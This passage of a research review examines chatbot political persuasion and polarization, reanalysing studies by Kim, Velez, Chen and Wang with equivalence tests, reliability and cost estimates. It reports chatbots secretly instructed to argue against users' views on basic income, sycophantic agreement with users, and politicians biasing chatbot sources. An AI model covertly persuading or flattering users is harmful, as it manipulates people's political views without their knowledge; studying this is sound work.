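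*The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) makes the general point that one result can be significant and another not, without the two differing significantly from each other. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives an example with p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect were zero. If two identical experiments give p = 0.005 and p = 0.2, their estimates are only about 1.5 standard errors apart, even though the p-values look like strong evidence and no evidence. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error 1.4 times as large as either one's, so the gap is only about 1.1 times its own standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

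### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

Lakens (2017) describes the usual remedy for the second problem, an equivalence test. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. They then test whether the data rule out effects of 0.10 or more, and effects of −0.10 or less, using a separate test for each. If the data rule out both, researchers can conclude that any effect is too small to matter. With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10.

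The table applies these bounds to three invented results.

| Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.14 to 0.18 | −0.11 to 0.15 | Unclear |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.09 | Too small to matter |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.09 | Above zero, but too small to matter |

The first two results have the same estimate, and neither is significant, but only the second supports a claim that nothing important happened.

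The result of an equivalence test depends on its bounds, so researchers should set them before they see the data. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* describes several ways to choose them. When researchers claim that feelings changed and opinions did not, it seems fair to ask for similar bounds on both. If they treat a change of 0.10 standard deviations in warmth as meaningful, they should treat the same change in opinion as meaningful too.

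### The null result on people's own positions

The supplement to the paper by Kim and colleagues gives intervals for attitude polarization, or movement away from the midpoint, again compared with people who talked to an ally that agreed with them. The 90% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Chatbot | Estimate (points) | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −1.37 | −3.03 to 0.29 | −2.76 to 0.02 |
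| Other party, agreed | 1.05 | −0.53 to 2.63 | −0.27 to 2.38 |
| Other party, disagreed | −0.71 | −2.36 to 0.94 | −2.10 to 0.68 |

All three results pass an equivalence test if the smallest change that matters is 3 points, but none passes if it is 2 points. The data therefore rule out a shift anywhere near the 9-point average in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, but not a small one. Small shifts matter in this paper, where Kim and colleagues describe a 2-point change in affective polarization as equivalent to about three years of change in American partisan animosity.

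The next table tests whether feelings changed more than positions did. It divides each effect by the spread left in people's answers after the regression accounts for their characteristics and earlier answers. Positive numbers mean less polarization. The differences were calculated before rounding.

| Chatbot | Affective polarization | Own position | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.12 (−0.06 to 0.30) |
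| Other party, agreed | 0.39 | −0.09 | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.66) |
| Other party, disagreed | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.17 (−0.02 to 0.35) |

The intervals are calculated as if the two outcomes were uncorrelated, because the paper doesn't report their correlation. A positive correlation would narrow them. The disagreeing opponent's interval would exclude zero with a correlation of about 0.2, but the disagreeing ally's would require about 0.56, which seems unlikely.

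The evidence that persuasion and polarization moved separately is strong for the opponent who agreed with participants and weak for the ally who disagreed with them. But the agreeing opponent told participants they were right, so it had nothing to persuade them of. The fact that it changed their feelings without changing their views is interesting for understanding feelings. It is only weak evidence about whether a chatbot that does change people's views would leave their feelings unchanged.

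#### A comparison in which persuasion cancels out

Kim and colleagues also pool the two surprising chatbots (the disagreeing ally and the agreeing opponent) and compare them with the two unsurprising ones. The difference in attitude polarization is 0.20 points, with a 95% interval from −0.89 to 1.28. This comparison could miss real changes in people's positions, even though it looks like their most precise evidence that positions didn't change, because each pair contains one chatbot that agreed and one that disagreed. If people moved toward whatever their chatbot argued, the agreeing chatbot would make them more extreme and the disagreeing one more moderate, and the two movements would cancel within each pair.

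To look for persuasion, the chatbots that disagreed should be compared with the ones that agreed:

(−1.37 − 0.71) / 2 − (0 + 1.05) / 2 = −1.57

Zero represents the comparison group. This contrast uses the same four groups with the same weights as the published one, so its standard error should also be about 0.55, which would give a 95% interval of about −2.6 to −0.5. People whose chatbot disagreed with them ended up slightly less extreme than people whose chatbot agreed, as we would expect if the chatbots persuaded them.

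The shift is similar for people who discussed the economy (1.4 points) and those who discussed something else (1.7), but it comes almost entirely from Democrats (2.8 points, against 0.2 for Republicans). The analysis was unplanned and the 1.6-point shift is small, but the data fit a small persuasive effect better than no persuasion.

#### Agreeing with your own words

Participants rated a summary of their own opinion, so most ratings presumably started near the top of the scale, although Kim and colleagues do not report the average. Ratings could then fall much further than they could rise. This ceiling would hide much of the persuasion by the two agreeing chatbots, including the one in the comparison group.

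The summary also covered less than the conversation, because the software instructed GPT-4.1 to express only one of the participant's ideas, while the chatbot responded to everything the participant had written. A person who wrote about tariffs, prices and factory jobs might change their mind about the jobs and still agree completely with a summary sentence about prices.

Distance from the midpoint is a reasonable measure of persuasion for people who start above 50, provided the researcher reverses its sign when the chatbot disagrees. It fails for people who start below 50, because a rise toward an agreeing chatbot's position counts as moderation. Probably few people rate their own view that low. Measuring movement toward the chatbot's position directly would avoid the problem.

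### Noisy questions and easy questions

Two outcomes can appear to move by different amounts because one question is noisier. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. The rest is noise, such as careless use of the slider. Noise increases the standard deviation, so it shrinks an effect measured in standard deviations:

observed effect = true effect × √reliability

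Suppose a chatbot's true effect on both warmth and opinion is 0.20 standard deviations. If the reliability is 0.81 for warmth and 0.49 for opinion, the observed effects will be 0.18 and 0.14. Even if a huge experiment found this difference significant, it would show only that the opinion question was less reliable. Dividing each effect by the square root of its reliability corrects the problem if reliability is estimated well. Averaging several questions reduces it. If single questions have a reliability of 0.5, the average of three equally good ones has a reliability of 0.75.

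Kim and colleagues measured participants' own positions with one question and affective polarization with two feeling thermometers, one for each party, so the polarization measure contains noise from two answers.

Some outcomes are also easier to move because they repeat what the chatbot said. A chatbot that first tells the user that many Republicans agree with them has nearly supplied the answer to a later question about what Republicans think. Argyle and colleagues may have had a similar problem when their model appealed to tolerance in conversations about schools and the survey then asked about respect for opponents. To give a thermometer rating, people must draw a conclusion that the chatbot never stated, so we would expect ratings to move less even if the conversation affected beliefs and feelings equally. One remedy is to ask about an issue that the chatbot never mentioned. If people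 now place the parties closer together on that issue too, they have learned something more general than what the chatbot told them.

### Testing many outcomes at once

Kim and colleagues made 21 comparisons on measures of polarization, enough to expect about one false positive if nothing had any effect. They therefore report q-values, which limit the expected share of false positives among the results they call significant.

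This kind of correction doesn't prevent false negatives, and stricter corrections make them more common. Seven outcomes also form 21 pairs, and in any of them one outcome might move while the other doesn't. Such a pair is easy to find afterwards, so researchers should name the pair they care about in advance.

The q-values can also mislead readers who treat them as p-values. In the pooled comparison, attitude polarization has a p-value of 0.722 but a q-value of 0.115. The q-value is lower because the method adjusts for how many results in the set look real, and most of them do. It does not mean that the effect on people's positions was nearly significant.

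### Asking the same question twice

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested whether asking a question before the treatment changes the treatment's effect. Researchers used to worry that it would, because people want to seem consistent. The study ran the same experiments with and without repeated questions. The preprint, *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, reports that across six studies the repeated questions made estimates much more precise and added "little to no bias". A large partial replication, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, varied the design of six classic political science experiments in three samples totaling 13,163 people, and mostly supports asking questions both before and after the treatment.

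Including people's earlier answers in the regression can make estimates much more precise. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a regression that includes them explains 81% of the variation in affective polarization afterwards. Without those answers, the researchers would have needed roughly five times as many participants for the same precision.

These reassuring results may not extend to a question about a statement people have just written and approved, because the pressure to stay consistent is probably stronger there than for an ordinary survey question. A control group doesn't remove this problem, since consistency can shrink the treatment effect itself. If a third of participants repeat their first answer, a true effect of 3 points would be measured as 2. Thermometer ratings would be less affected if people don't remember whether they answered 27 or 31. Researchers could check for consistency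 pressure by asking a random half of the participants for their position only after the chat.

### Answering as the researchers want

Demand effects could make persuasion and polarization appear to move separately when they did not. Participants who wanted to please the researchers might raise their thermometer ratings but leave their positions alone, because saying that you feel warmer toward your opponents is easy and gracious, while dropping an opinion you wrote out ten minutes earlier is embarrassing.

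The best evidence against large demand effects comes from *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2019). Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. Telling them did not change the treatment effects. Even paying people to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently produce demand effects.

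*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses Sood's objection that participants may have failed to respond to these hints because they weren't paying attention. If so, the finding may not carry over to chatbots, which require more attention than a paragraph in a survey. The typical participant in the experiment by Kim and colleagues spent about 30 seconds reading each message and another 30 to 45 seconds writing a reply. Participants who are this engaged have more opportunity to work out what the study is about.

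de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately hinted at what they wanted in 11 standard tasks from experimental economics. From the responses, they estimated bounds on demand effects that averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they call modest. That is modest next to the 0.36 standard deviations of persuasion in the open conversation run by Velez and colleagues. But the effects on affective polarization in the study by Kim and colleagues were only 0.10 to 0.18 standard deviations of people's initial scores. A later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. For effects this small, it would still be worth giving a random group of participants the same kind of hint and measuring how much each outcome responds.

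### Why mediation analysis can't settle the matter

When opinions and feelings both change, researchers often use mediation analysis to try to determine whether the change in opinions caused the change in feelings. They estimate how much the chatbot changed opinions, then how strongly opinions predict feelings among people who had the same treatment. They multiply the two estimates to get the part of the effect on feelings that supposedly passed through opinions.

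Mediation analysis can mislead because random assignment determines who talks to the chatbot, but not who changes their mind. In a hypothetical experiment, half of the participants are in a receptive mood. The chatbot's arguments move their opinions by 10 points, and its courtesy makes them 10 points warmer toward opponents. The other half don't change at all. A mediation analysis would attribute all the added warmth to changed opinions, because everyone whose opinion moved also became warmer. But a courteous chatbot that made no arguments would have warmed the same people just as much.

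Measuring opinions before feelings in the survey doesn't help, because both may already have changed during the chat, in either order. Controlling for mood would help in this example, but researchers can never be sure they have measured everything that makes a person receptive. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* notes that statisticians have criticised mediation analysis for decades for its implausible assumptions, and that psychologists have largely ignored the criticism. The mediation analysis by Zhu and colleagues has the same weakness.

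Researchers could instead vary the treatment, for example by writing ten versions of a chatbot that share the same manner but range from weak arguments to excellent ones. If changed opinions make people warmer toward opponents, the more persuasive versions should also produce more warmth. This is better evidence than a mediation analysis, but it isn't proof, since excellent arguments might also increase warmth by making opponents seem more intelligent.

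### A design that would separate the outcomes

The most convincing experiment would try to move each outcome on its own. One ingredient would be an argument about a policy, such as the minimum wage, with no mention of who holds which view. The other would be an accurate account of what members of the other party are like, with no mention of the policy. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to a chatbot with one ingredient, both or neither, and every version would be equally polite. The chatbot with neither would discuss something unrelated. Suppose the results, in standard deviations with 90% intervals, were these:

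| Ingredient | Effect on own position | Effect on warmth toward the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Argument about the policy | 0.30 (0.25 to 0.35) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) |
| Account of the other party | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.06) | 0.25 (0.20 to 0.30) |

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and it is much harder to explain away than a single null result. An insensitive measure can't explain why the argument had little effect on thermometer ratings, because the account of the other party changed those ratings. The policy question was also sensitive enough to detect a change, since the argument shifted people's answers to it.

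The researchers would write the policy statement themselves and recruit people who rate it between about 30 and 70, so that everyone has room to move both ways. They would use at least three questions for each outcome and preregister the equivalence bounds and the test of the difference. A random part of the sample would skip the questions before the chat, to check for consistency pressure, and the researchers would tell another part what they expected, to check for demand effects.

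An experiment would need about 4,400 people to get intervals as narrow as those in the table if it asked its survey questions only after the chat. It would need about 1,100 if it also asked them before the chat and those answers explained three-quarters of the variation in the later ones. Several persuasion experiments have been larger than that.

If the argument also made people feel warmer toward the other party, the experiment would show that arguing about the minimum wage can improve those feelings, but it could not show whether people had to change their minds first.

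## How long the changes last and whether they occur outside experiments

Researchers measured most of the effects described so far by surveying people within minutes of a chat they were paid to have. How much these effects matter for politics depends on how much of them remains when people vote or next argue with an opponent, and on how often people have such chats outside experiments.

### What is left after a few weeks

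Dividing the later effect by the initial one gives a rough way to compare durability across studies. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that immigrants without legal status should qualify for in-state college tuition. On an average of three five-point questions, the chatbot moved people 0.363 points further than an unrelated video did. Five weeks later the difference was 0.206 points, so 57% of the effect remained. A three-minute video of a teacher supporting the same policy had an initial effect of 0.349 points, of which 56% remained, so the chatbot's effect was about as durable as the video's.

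Velez and colleagues measured an attitude over a longer period. In July 2026 they paid people to discuss social media and mental health with a chatbot. They had secretly instructed the chatbot to tell some people that social media is good for mental health and to give others a balanced account. After the discussions, the two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks, and this last difference could be due to chance.

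The table puts these results beside the follow-ups from earlier sections.

| Outcome | Study | Time since the chat | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude, various policies | *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Attitude, benefits for immigrants | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Attitude, social media | Velez and colleagues | 3 weeks, then 9 weeks | 58%, then 16% (could be chance) |
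| Distance of own view from the midpoint | Walter | About 1 month | Still significant |
| Warmth toward the other party | Lira Luttges and colleagues | 1 week | 10% (could be chance) |
| Affective polarization | Kim and colleagues | At least 4 weeks | No clear effect |
| Perceived gap between the parties | Kim and colleagues, agreeing opponent | At least 4 weeks | 37% (not significant after correction) |
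| Perceived distance from own party | Kim and colleagues, disagreeing ally | At least 4 weeks | 72% |

Attitude changes seem to outlast changes in warmth toward the other party, which had nearly vanished after a week. But the perceived gap between the parties kept about the same share of its initial change as attitudes did in the *Science* study. Of these two results, only the attitude change looks persistent, mainly because the *Science* study had many more participants and could distinguish a small remaining effect from zero. The follow-up could also have missed a lasting effect on affective polarization. If two-fifths of the agreeing opponent's 5.3-point effect had survived, the remaining 2 points would have been hard to detect among 1,627 people split into four groups.

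The share of the effect that remains also depends on how researchers measure opinion. When Chen and colleagues counted only whether people supported the tuition policy, the effect fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so 38% remained instead of 57%.

Some changes in feelings last. Prejudice against undocumented immigrants was still lower five weeks after the deep canvassing conversations, perhaps because people remember one person's story longer than a pleasant chat. None of the studies in the table can show whether changes in attitudes last longer than changes in feelings, because none changed both by similar amounts in the same people and asked about both at the same intervals.

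### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The social media test was a rehearsal for a field experiment, which tries out a treatment in something close to people's ordinary lives. Velez and colleagues emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them joined a chatbot platform that the researchers had built. It offered web search, voice conversations and a choice between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks:

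- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money or automation. They told the model to raise the topic at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. They paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations and let them talk about whatever they liked.

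Hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations toward the side the chatbot argued for, or 0.05 steps on a five-point scale. The 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much. Surveys during the eight weeks showed no sign that the effect of hidden persuasion was growing.

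The tenfold ratio compares an immediate effect with one that had partly faded. People in the open conversation answered immediately afterwards, while someone in the hidden persuasion group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, but cancelled it because the hidden persuasion had so little effect. If the open conversation had kept 36% to 57% of its effect, as in the table's results for policy attitudes, the effect after a month would have been 0.13 to 0.21 standard deviations, or four to six times that of eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

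Participants in the hidden persuasion group rated the chatbot 0.13 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 higher on bias than the control group did. They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it, but they sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the platform as much. A company that tried this might annoy some users without losing many of them within eight weeks.

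### Rare exposure, weak arguments or fading

The hidden persuasion might have had so little effect because people seldom encountered it, because a passing remark is a weak argument, or because the effect faded before the final survey.

Exposure was rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the treatment group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% of the group never saw a mention. The chatbot would have had even fewer opportunities to bring up other subjects, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

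The 0.034 figure is an average that includes people who never encountered the argument. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on those who did by dividing it by the increase in exposure that the treatment caused, which was 51 percentage points among people who took the final survey:

effect on people exposed = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The reported estimate is 0.068, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. It assumes that the instruction had no effect on people whose chatbot never argued the assigned side. If rare exposure were the whole explanation, the estimate should have been close to 0.36.

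To check whether the effect faded, Velez and colleagues examined the 24% of participants who had an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the survey. Among them, the estimated effect on those exposed was larger, at 0.14 standard deviations. The next table uses these estimates to break down the tenfold difference.

| Who | Effect (standard deviations) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
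| Everyone assigned to hidden persuasion | 0.034 | |
| Those exposed at least once | 0.068 | 2.0 |
| Those exposed, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 | 2.1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 2.6 |

On these figures, all three explanations contribute and none dominates. But the split between fading and weak arguments is uncertain, because the 0.14 estimate has a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.24, and because people with a recent opening may have talked about money more often throughout the experiment and so heard more arguments.

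The same models were more persuasive in a separate survey experiment, where one open conversation with DeepSeek V3.2 moved views on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations, and one with Claude Sonnet 5 moved them by 0.82. Their remarks in the field experiment may have been weaker mostly because they were short. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, about a quarter of the 212 in the open chat, and the effect was between a fifth and two-fifths as large.

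Velez and colleagues also found that people with more opportunities to hear the argument were no more persuaded, but this test could hardly have detected a benefit from repetition. They ranked participants by how often the chatbot could have raised basic income in their earlier conversations. The top third later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, and the bottom third had 0.78. If the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations came from about 1.2 such conversations per person, the extra 1.1 would add only about 0.03. The published interval, roughly converted to a comparison of those thirds, runs from about −0.10 to 0.08, which is too wide to distinguish an increase that small from zero.

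### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues use a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller, who separated receiving a message from accepting it. Someone has to encounter an argument and pay attention before it can convince them. In its simplest form:

share persuaded = share who receive the message × share of receivers who accept it

An argument that persuades 5% of the people who hear it, but reaches only 1% of the population, persuades 5 people in 10,000. Survey experiments pay all participants to receive the message, so they measure only how many people it persuades once they receive it.

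To include the cost of reaching people, Chen and colleagues divided the price of reaching one person by the chance of persuading them. They assumed that a completed chat produces a lasting gain of 5 percentage points, as in their experiment five weeks on. They then recruited people in three ways. An unpaid invitation on Meta's social media platforms cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model added about 5 cents, so the calculation is:

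$3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74 per persuaded voter

They assumed that video advertisements cost $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each, and that an advertisement on YouTube keeps only 1% of the effect it has in a survey, where people must watch carefully. The gain then shrinks from 5 percentage points to 0.05, so the cost per person persuaded is $0.05 / 0.0005, or $100.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed gain (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
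|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chat, unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chat, Meta invitation with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chat, paid survey website | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper only because Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement keeps 1% of its effect while a chat keeps all of it. The 1% came from the most pessimistic of the 12 experts they asked. The median expert expected an advertisement to keep 14%, which would lower its cost to about $7 per persuaded voter. Advertisements are cheaper than all three chatbot methods if they keep a little over 2% of their effect. If chats also kept only 14%, the cheapest chatbot method would cost about $340 per persuaded voter.

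Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may overstate the chatbot's effect, because people who came through Meta engaged with it less than survey participants did. Their assumptions make sense for a worst-case estimate of the danger from chatbots, but not for a campaign deciding how to spend its money.

They also doubt that campaigns could hold such chats on a large scale. The survey website had about 110,000 active American users, who would yield 5,500 votes at most. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the paid invitation, and 73 of them, less than 1%, sent the chatbot two or more messages.

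This is hard to see in people's own predictions. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. Average willingness to take part was near the middle of a seven-point scale, with no detectable difference between a campaign using a person and one using an AI. But participants judged the AI version less acceptable, by more than half a point in both countries, and thought worse of the organization behind it. A campaign could therefore lose goodwill even among people who never start the chat.

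A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay for an audience, so the field experiment gives a better estimate of its potential influence than the cost per chat does. On the experiment's ballot-style question, hidden persuasion gained 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Among ten million voters, 1 point would be 100,000 votes, which could decide a close election. But the interval includes zero, and the researchers expect people to be harder to persuade on a more polarized issue.

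### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Americans seldom brought up elections with Claude on their own, even as the midterms of November 2026 approached. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last full week of September. About 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked whom or what to vote for. At these rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks.

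The field experiment produced a similar figure. Between early August and late September, 1,501 of 202,521 conversations on the platform (0.74%) were about the midterms, even though the platform's users were more likely to vote than the average registered voter.

Both counts end more than a month before election day, and interest probably rose after that. In October, as Velez and colleagues note, NPR reported that people were asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote. Even 0.01% of ten million conversations is still a thousand requests for advice, all from people who have already received the message.

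Velez and colleagues cite a July 2026 *New York Times* report that some politicians have tried to change what chatbots say about them. One technique is generative engine optimization, or publishing material in a form that chatbots are likely to find and repeat. A campaign that uses it doesn't have to pay to recruit people for a chat. Velez and colleagues think that biased sources could have larger effects than their hidden instruction did, but they did not test this.

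None of these figures measures how many votes chatbots changed. About two weeks after the election, Tadepalli argued that there was no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, although every campaign had access to the technology. This is weaker evidence of harmlessness than it sounds, because an effect the size of the one in the field experiment was barely detectable with 2,566 randomly assigned people and would go unnoticed in an election result.

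### What changed on Reddit after ChatGPT

Researchers can also look for traces of chatbots in what people write. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. The data cover the months around ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and the same months a year earlier.

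The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. For example, "gun violence" counts as Democratic and "gas prices" as Republican. They used software to score how hostile and how toxic each comment was.

This is an observational study, since nobody randomly assigned people to a world with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison period from the change in the period of interest:

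effect = (after − before, 2022–23) − (after − before, 2021–22)

After the release, comments by liberal-leaning authors became about 0.003 more liberal, and those by conservative-leaning authors about 0.003 more conservative. Hostility fell by about 0.004 from an average of 0.504, and toxicity by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173. The shift in political slant is tiny on a scale 2 units wide. Wang and colleagues call it substantial because it would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, but that jump mostly reflects how tightly the scores cluster.

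Wang and colleagues conclude that ideological polarization rose while affective polarization fell. In this report's terms, the first result is a group divergence in what people posted. The second is not a fall in affective polarization, because hostility fell about equally toward both sides. For example, conservatives' hostility fell by 0.0058 in replies to fellow conservatives and by 0.0055 in replies to liberals. Wang and colleagues caution that their data show what people posted, not what they believed or felt.

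#### Whether ChatGPT was the cause

The method works only if, without ChatGPT, comments would have changed in the same way around November 30 in both years. The midterm elections of November 8, 2022 make that doubtful. Comments may have become calmer after the vote, and 2021 had no midterms to cause a similar change.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the shift in slant began before ChatGPT's release by repeating their analysis with release dates set three weeks, six months and a year too early. They found no polarization at those dates, which counts against the election as the cause of the shift. They describe no such checks for hostility, and testing earlier dates can't rule out events in December and January as the cause.

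The apparent polarization could also come from how the researchers sorted commenters. They labelled people liberal or conservative by their average slant from June 1 to December 1, 2021, a period that includes the whole "before" part of the comparison year. Someone with no real leaning who happened to write about gun violence that autumn would be labelled liberal. When that person's later comments averaged out to neutral, liberals in the comparison year would seem to drift toward the centre. This drift doesn't occur in 2022–23, because both the "before" and "after" comments fall outside the sorting period. Subtracting the comparison year's drift therefore makes liberals look as if they became more liberal after ChatGPT, and conservatives more conservative.

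This distortion would be strongest among people who post rarely, because averages based on only a few comments are noisier. Wang and colleagues found most of the polarization in this group. They attribute it to heavier use of ChatGPT, since these people's comments also became longer and more machine-like. That explanation could also be true. Sorting people only by their comments from before September 2021 would show how much of the result remains.

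Wang and colleagues propose sycophancy as the mechanism. Replies that seemed to come from a language model shifted toward the view in the post they answered, which reinforced agreement among allies and softened disagreement between opponents. This would fit the experiments in which flattering chatbots made people more extreme. However, the explanation depends on identifying AI-written comments, and the detection was poor. The researchers labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted. The average comment was given only a 28.6% probability of being human, even though three of the four three-month periods in the data came before ChatGPT existed.

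The fall in hostility doesn't depend on how Wang and colleagues sorted authors, and it also appeared among comments labelled as human. They suggest that polite AI-written comments changed the forum's norms, but the same pattern would appear if the forum had calmed down after an election. The study is compatible with polarization and civility changing separately, but it provides little evidence that chatbots caused either change.

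### Overstated danger or slow deployment

Experiments may overstate the risk of persuasion in ordinary use. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that the ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence. The evidence on exposure supports this. People rarely raise politics, hardly anyone accepted an invitation to a political chat, and a hidden campaign on a favourable topic barely moved opinion. A more persuasive model would not remove these obstacles. Chatbots from 2025 raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the older model in the cost study. If the same share of this larger effect lasted, the lowest cost per persuaded voter would fall from $48 to about $31, but no more people would agree to chat.

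The other reading is that operators have not yet learned to use what the models can do. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI probably does not yet persuade better than professionals outside the lab, but counts building relationships and capturing attention as kinds of persuasion, and a ten-minute chat about a policy tests neither. In the field experiment, Velez and colleagues also held the chatbot back by limiting it to brief remarks on one subject, giving it no special training in persuasion, and testing it on people who had known it for only four weeks and knew they were in a study.

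Current evidence supports the first reading much better for persuasion that a chatbot slips into unrelated conversations. Arguing more forcefully might work better, but it would also be easier to notice. Velez and colleagues had a model answer the same opening messages under the hidden instruction and under an openly persuasive one. Software trained to predict which replies people like rated the replies written under the hidden instruction higher in 67% of cases.

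There is much less evidence on how slanted answers affect people who ask about politics themselves. The closest test is the social media rehearsal, where the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. Hidden persuasion had about five times the effect there that it had in the main experiment. Voters who ask a chatbot how to vote, by contrast, have chosen the subject themselves and want an answer. Researchers could hardly measure how a slanted reply changes these voters' choices before a real election without risking a change in the result.
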